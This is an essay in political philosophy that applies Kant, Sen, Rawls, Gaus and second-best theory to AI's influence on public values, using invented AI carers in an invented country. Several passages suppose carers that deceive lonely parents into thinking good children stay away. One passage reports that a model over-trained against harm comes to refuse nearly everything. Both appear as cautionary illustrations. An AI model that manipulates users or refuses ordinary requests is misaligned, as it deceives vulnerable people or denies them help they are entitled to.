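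Kant's test is stricter because he applies it to the law itself. The corresponding question about AI is whether everyone affected could have agreed to its influence if they had known how it worked. AI carers that tell lonely parents that good children stay away would fail, because a whole people could hardly agree to be deceived for a company's convenience. But if the carers did the housework and the lifting, and visiting children found their parents in better spirits and concluded that love does not require nursing, people could agree to that influence.

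The test also covers AI that keeps values as they are. Kant holds that no people could impose on itself a law making a church's doctrines permanent, because it would stop their descendants from correcting past mistakes. Carers programmed to remind every family for ever of the duties that a majority accepted at year zero would fail the test for the same reason. To reach any of these verdicts, investigators would need the carers' design documents and records of what the machines said to people, but not the no-AI figure.

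However, the redefined test no longer measures anything, because it gives the same verdict on the carers whether they caused all of the fall in support or none of it. The test helps with legitimacy but doesn't show what caused the change or whether it was for the better.

It also misses influence that nobody designed. The assistants in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, for example, slow value change without deceiving anyone. Carers might weaken a duty just as unintentionally. Children visit less because there is less to do, their own children grow up without seeing anyone nurse a grandparent, and after twenty years the duty seems strange. Each family might have agreed to each step. Such slow change is a large part of what worries people about AI and values. The original no-AI world is obscure, but measured against it, this change at least counts as an effect of AI.

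Finally, the verdict now depends on how one defines steering. A critic who counts every recommendation as steering will find it everywhere, while a maker who counts only outright lies will find almost none. This is a milder form of the old objection to Rousseau. But the definition is at least written down, so opponents can dispute it, as readers can dispute Kant's list of voters.

A government deciding whether to pay for another hundred thousand AI carers could use such a test to exclude models that deceive their users. It would still not know how the remaining models would affect people's sense of duty, or whether they would be better for the country than hiring more nurses.

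## Sen's argument for comparing the options we have

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to first describing a fully just society and then judging actual societies by it. On his view, a government can choose well between more AI carers and more nurses even though no perfect way to look after old people is available. If his objection also holds for value change, people could compare the policies open to them without asking what the no-AI world is like.

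Sen made his case in a 2006 article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, and in a lecture, *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2008). His fullest statement is a book with the same title as the lecture (Sen, 2009).

### Paintings and mountains

Sen argued mainly against John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, and then fair equality of opportunity. After that, they would allow inequalities of income and wealth only where these benefit the worst-off, which Rawls called the difference principle.

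Rawls also described a *well-ordered society*, whose members all accept the same principles of justice, whose institutions and members live up to them, and where everyone knows this. *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent* (Hinsch, 2011) explains that imagining this society lets Rawls work out the principles before dealing with people who break the rules, and that it gives reformers a goal.

Sen calls a standard of this kind "transcendental" because it identifies the perfect arrangement and groups everything else together as imperfect. When he gave his lecture in 2007, more than 40 million people in the United States had no medical insurance. He asked his audience to compare that country with one that had all its other problems but insured everyone. Neither is perfectly just, but the second is surely more just than the first. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and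 Mary Wollstonecraft all wanted to abolish slavery. A theory that required them to cure every other injustice at the same time would have given them little help.

Sen argues that we don't need a perfect standard to compare two options. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world. Similarly, someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dali without knowing what a perfect picture would look like.

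Sen argues that a perfect standard is also not *sufficient* for ranking two societies, because a description of the perfect society does not determine which of them is closer to it. Societies can depart from the standard in different fields, such as liberty and the distribution of income, and in several ways within one field, since a government may restrict speech, movement or worship. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each departure.

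Anyone who tried to rank policies by their distance from the no-AI world would face the same difficulty, even if that world were fully known. Suppose an oracle tells the government of the invented country what share of its adults would hold each of two values without AI. The first is that children should care for their ageing parents in person, and the second is that neighbours should look in on old people who live alone. Policy P, which buys AI carers, would leave support for the first value 9 percentage points below its no-AI figure and support for the second 1 point below. Policy Q, which hires nurses, would leave support for both values 6 points below.

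If officials add up the gaps, P is closer to the no-AI world, with 10 points against 12. If they go by the largest gap, Q is closer, with 6 against 9. If they use straight-line distance, Q is also closer, with about 8.5 against 9.1. The order also depends on how much each value matters. If the duty to parents has weight *w* and neighbourliness has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sum of the gaps is 9*w* + (1 − *w*) for P and 6 for Q, so P is closer whenever *w* is below 0.625. The oracle cannot tell the officials which *w* to use, because that is not a fact about the no-AI world.

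This example leaves out Sen's other difficulties. People can hold a value less firmly without giving it up, so the share of adults who hold it measures only one dimension of the value. The carers may also mislead their users, and no survey scale can express those lies as a percentage-point change in that share.

Hinsch thinks Sen gives up too soon on judging options by their distance from the ideal. In his book, Sen describes someone who prefers red wine to white but may still prefer plain white to a mixture of the two. The mixture is more like red wine than white wine is, so being more like the best option does not make something better. Hinsch replies that the mixture resembles red wine in colour, and perhaps in chemical composition, but not in taste. If we count every feature that matters and give each the right weight, he argues, options closer to the ideal will be better. But people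 must then know which features of wine matter, and how much, before they can measure closeness, so they cannot learn this by measuring it.

### Ranking some options but not others

Sen shows that people who keep choosing the better of two options need not arrive at the best one. Pairwise comparisons are certain to identify a best option only if there are finitely many options, every pair has a ranking, and the rankings are consistent, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Sen expects many pairs to stay unranked permanently, some because information is missing and others because people cannot weigh one consideration against another even with all the information.

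In Sen's best-known example, three children quarrel over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. In the Carnegie Council's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the book, Sen says that nobody can immediately dismiss any of these claims and that the decision may be partly arbitrary. He also doubts that justice alone can settle whether a top tax rate of 40% is better than one of 41%. But he thinks people can agree that slavery, torture and the neglect of the sick are unjust. A ranking that orders some pairs of options but not others is called a *partial ordering*.

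Such a ranking can still be useful. Suppose officials in the invented country ignore cost and score four policies from 0 to 10 on how safe old people are at night and how much human company they have.

| Policy | Safety at night | Human company |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 3 | 4 |
| Hire nurses | 7 | 8 |
| Buy truthful AI carers | 8 | 5 |
| Buy AI carers that discourage visits | 8 | 2 |

One policy beats another if it is better on one criterion and at least as good on the other. Nurses beat carrying on as now. Truthful carers beat both carrying on as now and the carers that discourage visits. This test doesn't rank the other three pairs, including nurses and truthful carers, so no policy beats all the others. But the government can rule out two of the four policies without deciding how much safety matters compared with company.

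Agreement among people can settle more pairs. Nurses do 3 points better than truthful carers on company and 1 point worse on safety, so anyone who gives safety less than three quarters of the total weight will prefer nurses. If every citizen gives it less than that, they all rank nurses first, although they disagree about the weights. If a few citizens care about almost nothing except safety, this agreement fails, and the government is left with the same two policies as before.

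The no-AI world does not appear in the table because no government can choose it. Carrying on as now differs from that world because AI carers have already spread and people's values have already changed.

### What comparisons need

Sen's critics mostly grant that people can compare two mountains without thinking of Everest, but they reply that nobody can do so without a criterion such as height. Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, points out that Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, but that the Matterhorn may be the harder climb. If the criterion is difficulty, K2 might be the supreme mountain instead of Everest. Once people choose a criterion, they can use it to find the supreme mountain and to rank the lesser ones.

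Boot thinks that a theory of justice works in the same way. The theory determines both which society is perfect and how imperfect societies rank, and the perfect society itself does not determine the ranking. Suppose one society gives children fairer chances at school and another spreads income more equally. Rawls puts fair opportunity before the distribution of income, so by his theory the society with the fairer schools is more just. We can tell this without measuring how far either society is from the well-ordered society. Boot concludes that Sen is wrong to treat identifying perfect justice and comparing imperfect societies as separate tasks, because both use the same criteria.

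In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, Valentini asks what Sen's easy cases prove. People can see that a society with arbitrary arrests is less just than the same society without them. They can see this without a theory of a perfect society, but also without any other theory. Theories become useful when people disagree or feel unsure. Valentini's example is whether a society that arrests some citizens arbitrarily is more or less unjust than one that leaves some of them destitute.

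Robeyns (2010), in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, gives a more detailed case. One welfare state has low taxes and many badly paid jobs, so more of its people are poor, and its poor are worse off. Another has high taxes, a decent minimum wage and good benefits, but more long-term unemployment. Judging which is more just requires deciding whether poverty is worse than long-term unemployment, and Robeyns observes that people appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity in political arguments. She agrees with Sen that a perfect standard cannot settle such cases by itself and that philosophers spend too much time on theories of perfect justice, but she doesn't think they can do without them.

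These replies show that comparisons need criteria and, in hard cases, weights. It is less clear that they also need a perfect end state. Hinsch argues that they always involve one, because any set of criteria describes an ideal that would meet all of them in full. In the table, this would be a policy that scores 10 for safety and 10 for company. Officials can imagine such a policy, but it does not affect the ranking of the four they have. Some criteria, such as height, have no highest value. As Estlund (2016) observes in *Just and Juster*, nothing can be perfectly tall. Sen seems to be right that people can compare options without a perfect end state, though his critics are right that they still need reasons for preferring one option to another.

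A follower of Kant could accept both points. Sen's examples treat the ideal as a supreme object, which is closer to Plato, who held that ordinary things are imperfect copies of perfect forms, than to Kant. In his book Sen remarks that knowing the Mona Lisa to be the best picture would not help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Van Gogh. A Kantian would answer that the useful part of such a judgment is the reasons for it. If a critic admires the Mona Lisa for how much feeling Leonardo conveys with a slight smile, other people can ask whether this is a good reason, and whether Picasso or Van Gogh does something comparable. An ideal used this way guides judgment by making people state their reasons and test them on new cases. This is a good defence of ideals that come with reasons, but the no-AI world comes with none, since nobody has claimed that it is good.

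### When principles conflict

Boot also argues that Sen's method helps least where people disagree most. Suppose three parties must decide how much attention a society should pay to need, total welfare and liberty. The first party ranks them in that order. The second puts liberty first, then need, then welfare. The third puts welfare first, then liberty, then need. Two of the three parties rank need above welfare, two rank welfare above liberty, and two rank liberty above need. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and whichever principle the parties put first, a majority would prefer another.

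Sen knows this problem well, having spent much of his career on *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings into one. He hopes that better information and public discussion will bring people closer together, and does not rely on majority votes alone. Boot doubts that they will, because the parties may all be well informed and reasonable yet weigh the principles differently. In that case no ranking has everyone's support, and a partial ordering leaves all three principles unranked.

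Boot presents Rawls's order of priority as the solution. But a party that puts welfare first will not accept an order that puts liberty first, so Rawls's theory would give that party an answer without persuading it. Boot admits that some claims may be too evenly balanced for any theory to rank. If so, the gap in Sen's ordering accurately reflects the disagreement. The gap is still a serious limitation, because the government of the invented country has to do something about its old people this year, even if people disagree about the weights.

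Hinsch argues that if the three children's claims to the flute cannot be reconciled, Sen should conclude that nobody can find a just solution, perfect or imperfect. But Hinsch doubts that the quarrel resembles the choice of a society's basic institutions. The children already know who made the flute and who can play it. Basic institutions come earlier, because they determine what people own and which skills they have a chance to learn. People may therefore find it easier to agree on them, though Hinsch does not claim that they will agree.

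### What "juster" leaves out

Estlund accepts, for the sake of argument, Sen's claim that comparisons are all people need for choosing between policies. But he argues that if "juster" were the only word people had, they could no longer say that slavery is unjust, only that it is less just than something else. He considers whether "unjust" might work like "tall". A building counts as tall if it is taller than most others, and perhaps a practice counts as unjust if it is worse than most other ways of treating people. He rejects this because slavery would be unjust even if most people were slaves.

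A bare ranking gives the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. Estlund imagines a campaigner who wants to stop judges from accepting expensive gifts from people whose cases they will hear. The campaign may fail, and the campaigner could instead work on another cause that is sure to succeed. If ending the gifts would do twice as much for justice, a 50% chance of ending them is worth as much as certain success with the other cause. This reasoning is impossible with a bare ranking, because "twice as much" has no meaning there. To choose well under uncertainty, people need to know at least roughly how large the gaps are.

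Valentini suggests that there may be a limit to how just a society can become, in which case people would also want to know whether they had reached it. Robeyns adds that some people deny that any injustice remains. For example, many citizens of liberal countries believe that women and men already have full equality, and she argues that nobody can test that belief without saying what full equality would be. But a critic can refute it by showing one remaining injustice, which requires much less than a complete account of full equality.

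The corresponding question about value change is whether AI's influence on people was acceptable at all, which a ranking can't settle. If every AI carer on the market told lonely parents that good children stay away, the top-ranked carer would be the one that said it least often, and selling it would still be wrong. Judging legitimacy therefore requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Kant's test of whether everyone affected could have agreed draws such a line, while the no-AI world is only a baseline for measuring how far values have moved.

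Robeyns also worries, as does the philosopher John Simmons, that people who compare only the next step may take a wrong turn. She asks readers to imagine that a society's justice has a score, with 100 for full justice. The society is at 50. It can move to 70 now but never get past 80, or it can move to 55 now and later reach 95. Someone who compares only 70 with 55 will choose the path that ends up worse. Robeyns concludes that people need to know their ultimate goal. Her example supports a weaker conclusion, that people should compare whole paths and not just first steps. The choice depends on 80 and 95, and it would be the same if full justice scored 200 or had no set score.

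### What carries over to the no-AI world

Sen's critics defend Rawls by pointing out that the theory behind the well-ordered society sets out what matters and in what order, so it can rank imperfect societies too. The no-AI world has no such theory behind it. It is the result of a history, and nothing in that history shows whether a point of support for family duty matters more than a point of support for neighbourliness. The critics' defence therefore does not extend to the no-AI world, and Sen's argument works better against that world than against Rawls's theory.

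A baseline need not be good, so people who agreed on how to measure distance from it would still not know whether to prefer the policy with the smaller distance. For example, people who have seen daughters give up their jobs to care for parents may count policy P's 9-point gap on the duty to parents as progress.

If a defender of the no-AI standard added criteria, for instance that a policy is better if fewer old people feel abandoned, we could rank policies by those criteria alone. The no-AI world would then add as little as the imaginary policy that scores 10 for everything.

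The argument has one exception. Some people may hold that a public's values should be as free as possible from AI's influence, whatever those values are. Estlund compares justice with purity as well as with height, and purity is the better model for this view. One sample of water can be purer than another only because it is closer to pure water. In the same way, one policy leaves people's values freer of AI's influence than another only if it leaves them closer to what they would be without that influence. Nobody can rank policies P and Q by this criterion without some estimate of the no-AI world. People who hold this view would also need to weight the values, because P and Q affect two of them differently, and to explain why influence from AI is worse than influence from parents, employers or television. The most natural explanations are that AI systems deceive people, exploit their loneliness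 or answer to a few companies. Investigators can look for all of these in actual systems. The criterion then concerns deception or power, and applying it no longer requires an estimate of the no-AI world.

Sen shows that people can choose between nurses and carers without a perfect standard, but comparing future policies does not explain why support has already fallen from 60% to 45%. Explaining the fall still requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

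The answer also matters for the choice itself. The 9-point gap in policy P is a forecast, and officials who believe that the existing carers lowered support for family duty by 15 points will expect a larger drop from another hundred thousand of them than officials who believe they lowered it by 5. So Sen's comparisons also depend on unobservable worlds. The government will buy carers or hire nurses, and it will never see what the other policy would have done to the same people in the same years. But because both policies are open to it, it can first try each on a small scale, which it cannot do with a past without AI.

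### Training by better and worse

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that AI developers already work in Sen's way, and that their success counts against the need for ideals. His main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual way of training a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Developers use the judgments of these people, called annotators, to train a second system, the *reward model*, to score responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Some of the requests come from testers who try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, such as help with a crime. Annotators can see which of two responses is less harmful without picturing a perfectly just AI system, or thinking about justice at all.

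Pattison adds that developers fix failures as they arise, and that their rules are mostly prohibitions. He compares the work to climbing out of a pit, which people can do by several routes and without knowing where the highest mountain is. Language models have become much better at resisting requests for hateful or dangerous material, which he takes as evidence that people can make moral progress without an ideal. In a later version of the paper, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, Pattison calls alignment rare, high-stakes evidence against putting ideal theory first.

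There is good evidence for part of Sen's view, since developers did improve these systems without first describing a perfect one. But most of Pattison's examples are easy cases. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help a user burn down a house for the insurance money, and Valentini's point was that people need no theory for judgments like that. The success is weaker evidence for Sen's view in hard cases, such as whether a carer should encourage a tired daughter to visit more often.

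The annotators probably also rely on prior criteria when they compare. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three things they might be doing: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, providing independent evidence about some fact, or exercising an authority of their own. If they are extending the designers' judgments, the criteria came first and the comparisons only apply them. If they are providing evidence, there must be something for it to be evidence of. Only annotators with authority of their own come close to settling the matter by comparison alone, and even they presumably have reasons for their choices.

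One of Pattison's concessions supports Hinsch. Developers have found that a model trained against harm for too long stops answering questions, because a refusal almost never does harm. Pattison infers that the model was not aiming at perfect justice. That is true, but the criterion "least harmful" does describe a perfect system, one that refuses everything, and the training moved the model towards it. The annotators never had this ideal in mind and would have rejected it. So there is some practical use in asking what a system would be like if it fully met a set of criteria, even for people who don't want such a system.

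The method also departs from Sen on partial orderings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally make annotators choose one of two responses, without the option of calling them incomparable. The reward model then gives every response a number, so it ranks every pair, including pairs that a thoughtful person would leave unranked. If the three children's dispute over the flute came up in training, the reward model would score one answer highest, and its scores would not show that the annotators had found the question impossible to settle.

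Training on pooled comparisons does not guarantee even the part of the ranking on which everyone agrees. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes this training as a problem of social choice, since one system has to serve people who disagree. Sen would start with the pairs that everyone ranks the same way. But a reward model must also score responses that no annotator has compared, so it has to rely on general features of a response, such as its length or politeness. A simple model gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up. The weights that best fit all the comparisons overall may still rank a particular pair wrongly. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports an earlier proof that the best-trained model of this simple kind can reverse a preference that all the annotators share, and proves that the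 same failure can happen with some more flexible models, including neural networks with a single hidden layer.

Developers could follow Sen more closely by letting annotators answer that they cannot rank two responses, and by checking that the reward model never overturns a unanimous judgment. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) suggests using a partial ordering made up only of the rankings that everyone involved shares, which is close to Sen's method. In the invented country, such an ordering would let a developer rule out carers that discourage visits, but would leave open how often a truthful carer should remind a daughter to call.

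## Why moving closer to a standard can make things worse

A standard that cannot rank the available options might still give a direction, and people often use ideals in this way. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), cites the back cover of Rawls's *Justice as Fairness*, according to which American society had moved further from Rawls's idea of justice in the thirty years since he published it. Someone could similarly say that the invented country has moved away from the values it would have held without AI, and should turn back. That person would need to know which direction those values lie in, but not exactly what they are.

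### Stuck on the wrong hill

John Simmons's *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) gives the best argument for using ideals as directions. Sen had said that nobody needs to know about Everest to compare two lower mountains. Simmons replies that reformers want to reach full justice, not just somewhere a little higher. On his view, the heights of two lower peaks settle which one to climb only if both lie on feasible paths to the highest. Suppose peak A is higher than peak B, but A ends in a cliff, while a ridge runs from B to Everest. A climber who wants to reach Everest should go to B, but cannot know this without knowing where Everest is.

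Simmons worries that a series of improvements can lead away from the best outcome. Climbers in fog who always walk uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, where every step leads down, but they may have moved further from the mountain across the valley. Gaus (2018) gives a business example in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, Sony's work on its Betamax video recorders. A company can easily test small changes to a product and keep the ones that work. It may end up with a recorder that no small change would improve, although a different kind of machine would be far better.

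David Schmidtz replied on Sen's behalf in 2011. As Wiens (2014) reports in *Against Ideal Guidance*, Schmidtz denies that full justice exists, so nobody should aim for it. He thinks reformers should instead try to avoid bad conditions, and that a useful map would mark these as pits. In the invented country, carers that tell lonely parents that good children stay away are a pit, and officials can recognise it without any idea of what a perfect society would look like.

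This is a good answer for the worst cases, but it doesn't help with mediocre ones. A government could avoid every disaster and still be stuck with mediocre care, because small changes would make it worse, when much better care was possible.

Simmons's argument, however, depends on the ideal being a useful guide to the societies between it and our own. Economists have known since the 1950s that changing one feature of society at a time to match the ideal, which is the obvious way to use it, can make things worse.

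### The theory of second best

An economy wastes nothing when nobody can gain without someone else losing. Economists had worked out the conditions for this, one of which is that the price of each product equals the cost of making one more of it. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that a government does not always do best by enforcing as many of these conditions as it can. If something prevents an economy from meeting one of them, it is in general no longer best to meet the others, even where that is still possible. As an example of such an obstacle, the encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* gives a firm with enough market power to charge more than cost.

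Suppose a bus journey costs 2 euros to provide and the same journey by train costs 3. A bus company without rivals charges 4, and nobody can stop it. If the railway charges 3, as the ideal conditions require, passengers who like both equally will take the train, even though the bus uses less fuel and labour. If the railway charges 5, the train is 1 euro more expensive than the bus, which matches the difference in cost, and these passengers take the bus. But a fare of 5 also keeps some people at home who would have paid the 3 euros the train costs to provide. The best fare is therefore no longer 3, as it would be if nobody overcharged, but probably somewhere between 3 and 5.

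When an economy departs from the ideal in two or more ways, removing one departure may do harm, and adding another may help. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes this result but dismisses it as a blackboard exercise, arguing that public issues call for plausible judgment rather than proofs. That is a fair objection to calculating prices, such as train fares, from a theorem. Judging societies by their resemblance to a standard raises the simpler problem that moving closer to the standard may make a society worse.

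Care for the old can work like the fares. Suppose that without AI, most old people in the invented country would have relatives who lived nearby and had time to spare. AI carers changed both, because families felt free to move away for better jobs and to work longer hours. On a scale from 0 to 10, care would score 9 in the no-AI world, and it scores 6 in the country as it is, with AI carers and distant, busy relatives. Now suppose a government that admires the no-AI world bans the carers. The country then shares one feature with that world instead of none, but care falls to 3, because the carers are gone and the relatives are still distant and busy.

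The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, warns against reading too much into the theorem. It applies when the features of a society trade off against each other and the value of one depends on the others. Schwarz suggests that if each basic good instead adds its own amount to the total, and more of it is always better, then the best state people can reach is also the one closest to the ideal, as long as they measure closeness in those goods.

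Even with separate goods, moving closer to the ideal can make things worse if more is not always better. In Schwarz's example, the ideal amount of something is 7, people can only have less than 6, and the best amount within their reach is 2. Likewise, a bridge that stops just short of the far bank is worse than no bridge.

Safety at night and human company may well be goods of the kind Schwarz describes. A policy that gives old people more of both is better, and closer to a world in which they have plenty of both. But the no-AI world is defined by the absence of a technology, and how that absence affects old people's safety and company depends on where their relatives live and how long those relatives work. A government that wants to use Schwarz's defence therefore has to measure safety and company, not resemblance to the no-AI world.

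### Gaus's landscape

Gaus turned the mountains in this debate into a model with two separate measurements. Each point is a society, and its height is how just that society is. The horizontal distance between two points is how much the societies differ in the features that matter to justice, such as their institutions. In *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017), Wiens illustrates the second measurement with three societies. One distributes resources through unregulated markets, another through markets and redistributive taxes, and the third through central planning. The two with markets resemble each other more than either resembles the planned one, and we can see this before judging how just any of them is.

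If every step towards the ideal made a society more just, the landscape would look like Mount Fuji, and anyone could reach the top by walking uphill. The landscape becomes rugged when features affect each other. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman in which each of *N* features interacts with *K* others. If *K* is 0, each feature adds its own amount, and changing one feature moves the total only a little. If *K* is *N* − 1, every feature interacts with all the rest, and the score before a change doesn't help predict the score after it.

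The care example has three features, which gives eight possible states. The scores for the other five states are made up, like those for the first three.

| Relatives | Time to spare | AI carers | Features shared with the no-AI world | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | No | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Far | No | No | 1 | 3 |
| Near | No | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Far | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Near | No | No | 2 | 4 |
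| Far | Yes | No | 2 | 4 |
| Near | Yes | Yes | 2 | 10 |
| Near | Yes | No | 3 | 9 |

The country starts at 6, and any one change made alone makes care worse, which is the trap that worries Simmons. If relatives move back but still work long hours, they give up better jobs and can do little for their parents. If they work less but live far away, they lose income and still cannot visit often.

The best state scores 10. Relatives live near and have time, and machines do the lifting and keep watch at night. To get there, the country must pass through a state that scores 5. If a government headed for the no-AI world by banning carers first, the score would fall to 3, rise to 4, and only then reach 9. If the country had already reached 10, the only change that would bring it closer to the no-AI world would lower the score to 9.

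Gaus's example concerns four tasks: supplying public goods, supplying private goods, distributing incomes and allocating jobs. A society can leave each task to the market, to officials or to a vote, so there are 81 possible arrangements. At present, officials supply the public goods and markets do the rest, and the society scores 50. A socialist's ideal, which scores 100, keeps the market for private goods and leaves the other three tasks to a vote.

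If the society starts voting on public goods, it resembles the ideal more closely, but rich people can use their money to sway the vote, and the score may drop to 40. If officials instead take over the distribution of incomes, the society moves away from the ideal on Gaus's reading, because unelected experts gain power. This may still spread income more fairly and raise the score to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma *The Choice*. People can take the local gain and move away from the ideal, or accept a loss to get closer to it. If the ideal is to give much guidance, its followers must often accept the loss, because they could have found the local gains without it. Wiens replies that an ideal could also show people what they give up when they take the local gain. For that, they would need a fairly clear picture of the ideal.

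Gaus doubts that people can reliably score societies very different from their own, because they would have to predict how each society's institutions would work together. People have plenty of experience with markets for private goods, but none with a country where the market supplies public goods and allocates jobs, officials hand out private goods, and citizens vote on incomes. Social scientists can make a reasonable guess at the result of a single change, because most of the society stays the same. After several changes that alter one another's effects, they are guessing about a society that nobody has observed. If ten tasks instead of four could each be assigned to the market, officials or voters, there would be 59,049 arrangements. Gaus expects that people who got nearer to their ideal would revise it, and might find that they had already passed the society they should have been aiming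 for.

In the invented country, suppose bringing relatives back takes ten years, and giving them time requires a second change, to working life. Care scores 5 for those ten years and 10 for the next twenty. Compared with staying at 6, the country loses 10 points in the first period and gains 80 in the second. But the 10 is a forecast about a society two changes away. If that society scored only 6, the country would have lost 10 points for no gain. The plan is worth trying if the chance of the good result is better than one in eight, and the officials have no sound way to tell whether it is. Gaus argues that people usually cannot put probabilities on distant societies at all.

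How far a society is from the ideal also depends on who is judging. Gaus grants that another socialist could see official control of incomes as a step towards the ideal, in which case The Choice would disappear. He takes this as a reason to listen to people who see things differently, since they may notice a good option nearby that others have overlooked. People would also disagree about how close a society is to the no-AI world. A critic who misses human contact would say that a country full of nurses resembles that world, but one who misses family contact would disagree.

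Wiens uses the model to work out when Simmons is right. On a smooth landscape, people can reach the summit by walking uphill, without knowing where it is. On an extremely rugged one, a map with even small errors is useless, because a single step could lead almost anywhere. Simmons is right only about landscapes in between, where people can get stuck but can still learn something about distant ground. Whether actual societies are like that is an empirical question, and Gaus's doubts about forecasting also apply to answering it.

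### Whether ideals inform choices at all

In his earlier paper, Wiens argues that ideals don't help people decide what to do in an unjust society, even if they know the ideals perfectly. He says philosophers arrive at an ideal by taking values such as freedom and equality, assuming certain facts, and working out which principles would best realise the values given those facts. Rawls, for instance, assumed a society closed to the outside world, whose members want to act justly, so his principles are at best the right answer for such a society. Reformers need the principles that would best realise the same values within the limits they actually face.

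If Rawls's assumptions match the limits we actually face, his principles are right for us too. But we could only find this out by studying those limits and working out what is best within them, and then we would already have our answer. If the assumptions don't match, the best principles for us might still be the ones most like Rawls's. Wiens, citing Lipsey and Lancaster, argues that we can't know this without first finding the best attainable principles, and by then we no longer need the comparison.

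Others use an ideal as a standard for comparing societies, and Wiens offers a counterexample to this approach too. Capital crosses borders easily, workers do not, and the rich threaten to take their money abroad unless they get a bigger share. One society gives in, and the worst-off receive 100 while the richest receive 13,000. Another imposes strict limits, and the worst-off receive 90 while the richest receive 4,500. Rawls's difference principle favours giving in, because the worst-off then have more. Wiens thinks the second society is truer to the freedom and equality that Rawls cared about, since it refuses to let an elite dictate terms. Some people will disagree, perhaps especially poor families who would lose a tenth of their income. But the example shows that a principle that suits one set of facts can become doubtful under another.

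In *Norms, Evaluations, and Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Jubb (2016) argues that this debate rests on an assumption that defenders of ideals need not accept. He separates norms, which require people to act in certain ways, from evaluations, which rank things such as paintings or societies. Sen and Wiens begin with evaluations and treat norms as a means of reaching a higher-ranked society. Rawls begins with the norm that citizens must treat each other as free and equal, and his ideal describes a society in which they fully do so. Anyone who thinks political theory exists to rank options will find that description useless, but Jubb attributes this to their starting point, not to a fault in the ideal.

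Jubb also denies that a principle loses all its force when the facts change. Rawls assumed a closed society, but the reasons against a state torturing its inhabitants still hold once it opens its borders. Wiens also passes over one use that Simmons finds for ideals. Besides supplying a goal and showing which injustices are most urgent, an ideal helps people see what they may do to each other while pursuing that goal. Reformers who cared only about reaching a better society might forcibly remove anyone who got in their way.

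Jubb adds that ranking options requires forecasts of everything a policy will do, whereas people can obey a rule against killing with much less information. He admits that no formula converts an ideal into advice for an unjust society. He doesn't try to prove that norms can be basic, but he shows that Wiens's argument is weaker against people who believe that norms can be.

In the invented country, Jubb's point supports a rule against deceiving old people, which holds in all eight states in the table, whoever does the caring. It does not support using the no-AI world as a standard, because that world contains no norm whose reasons could carry over. Some daughters in that world may be nursing their parents because their brothers refused.

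### The no-AI world as a target

Simmons's argument requires a highest peak and a feasible path to it, and the no-AI world provides neither. Nobody can reach that world from here. If the invented country switched off every AI system in year ten, its families would still live where they had moved, and its people would remember using AI. They might come to value family duty more than people in the no-AI world do, out of relief, or less, out of resentment at the extra work.

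The no-AI world works as a baseline whether care there scores 9 or 2, so no one needs to claim that it is a peak. A campaigner who does claim this would need evidence about a society at least as hard to forecast as Gaus's distant arrangements.

The remaining, more modest proposal is to restore single features of the no-AI world, including single values. Suppose researchers somehow established that 52% of adults in the no-AI world believe that children should care for their parents in person, against 45% in the actual country. A government might then run a campaign to close the 7-point gap. In the no-AI world, people who hold that belief have relatives who live near and have time. In the actual country, the campaign might mostly make people feel guilty about parents they cannot reach, or push daughters out of work. It might also lead families to move closer and employers to shorten hours,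 which would lead to the best state in the table. The government could not tell which of these would happen just from knowing that the belief is more common in the no-AI world.

The theory of second best gives no reason to leave things as they are, either. We have no more reason to think the present combination of features is the best available than any other. If officials think shorter working hours would help old people, they can explain why and test this in a few towns. Their case doesn't depend on whether people would also have worked shorter hours without AI.

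## Comparing options when the values of those who judge are changing

Anyone who compares two policies judges them by some set of values. By Sen's argument, a government can choose between AI carers and nurses without a perfect standard, but the argument works best if the people comparing them keep roughly the same values. AI carers may change those values. The public could then prefer nurses at launch and AI carers ten years later, without having learned anything new about either.

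Suppose researchers in the invented country score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the average adult believes that children should care for their parents in person. The score starts at 70. Each year the makers offer a better carer that would lower the score by 5 points. The public considers a shift of up to 5 points from the current score a fair exchange for better care, and refuses anything larger. In the first year it accepts a fall from 70 to 65, and the next year, judging from 65, it accepts a fall to 60. After ten years the score is 20.

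The public approved every step. But the public of year zero, which tolerated anything from 65 to 75, would have refused a move to 20. The public of year ten tolerates anything from 15 to 25, so it is content at 20 and would refuse to go back to 70. This can happen without anyone being careless or deceived, because each year people compared the new carer with the current one and never compared year ten with year zero.

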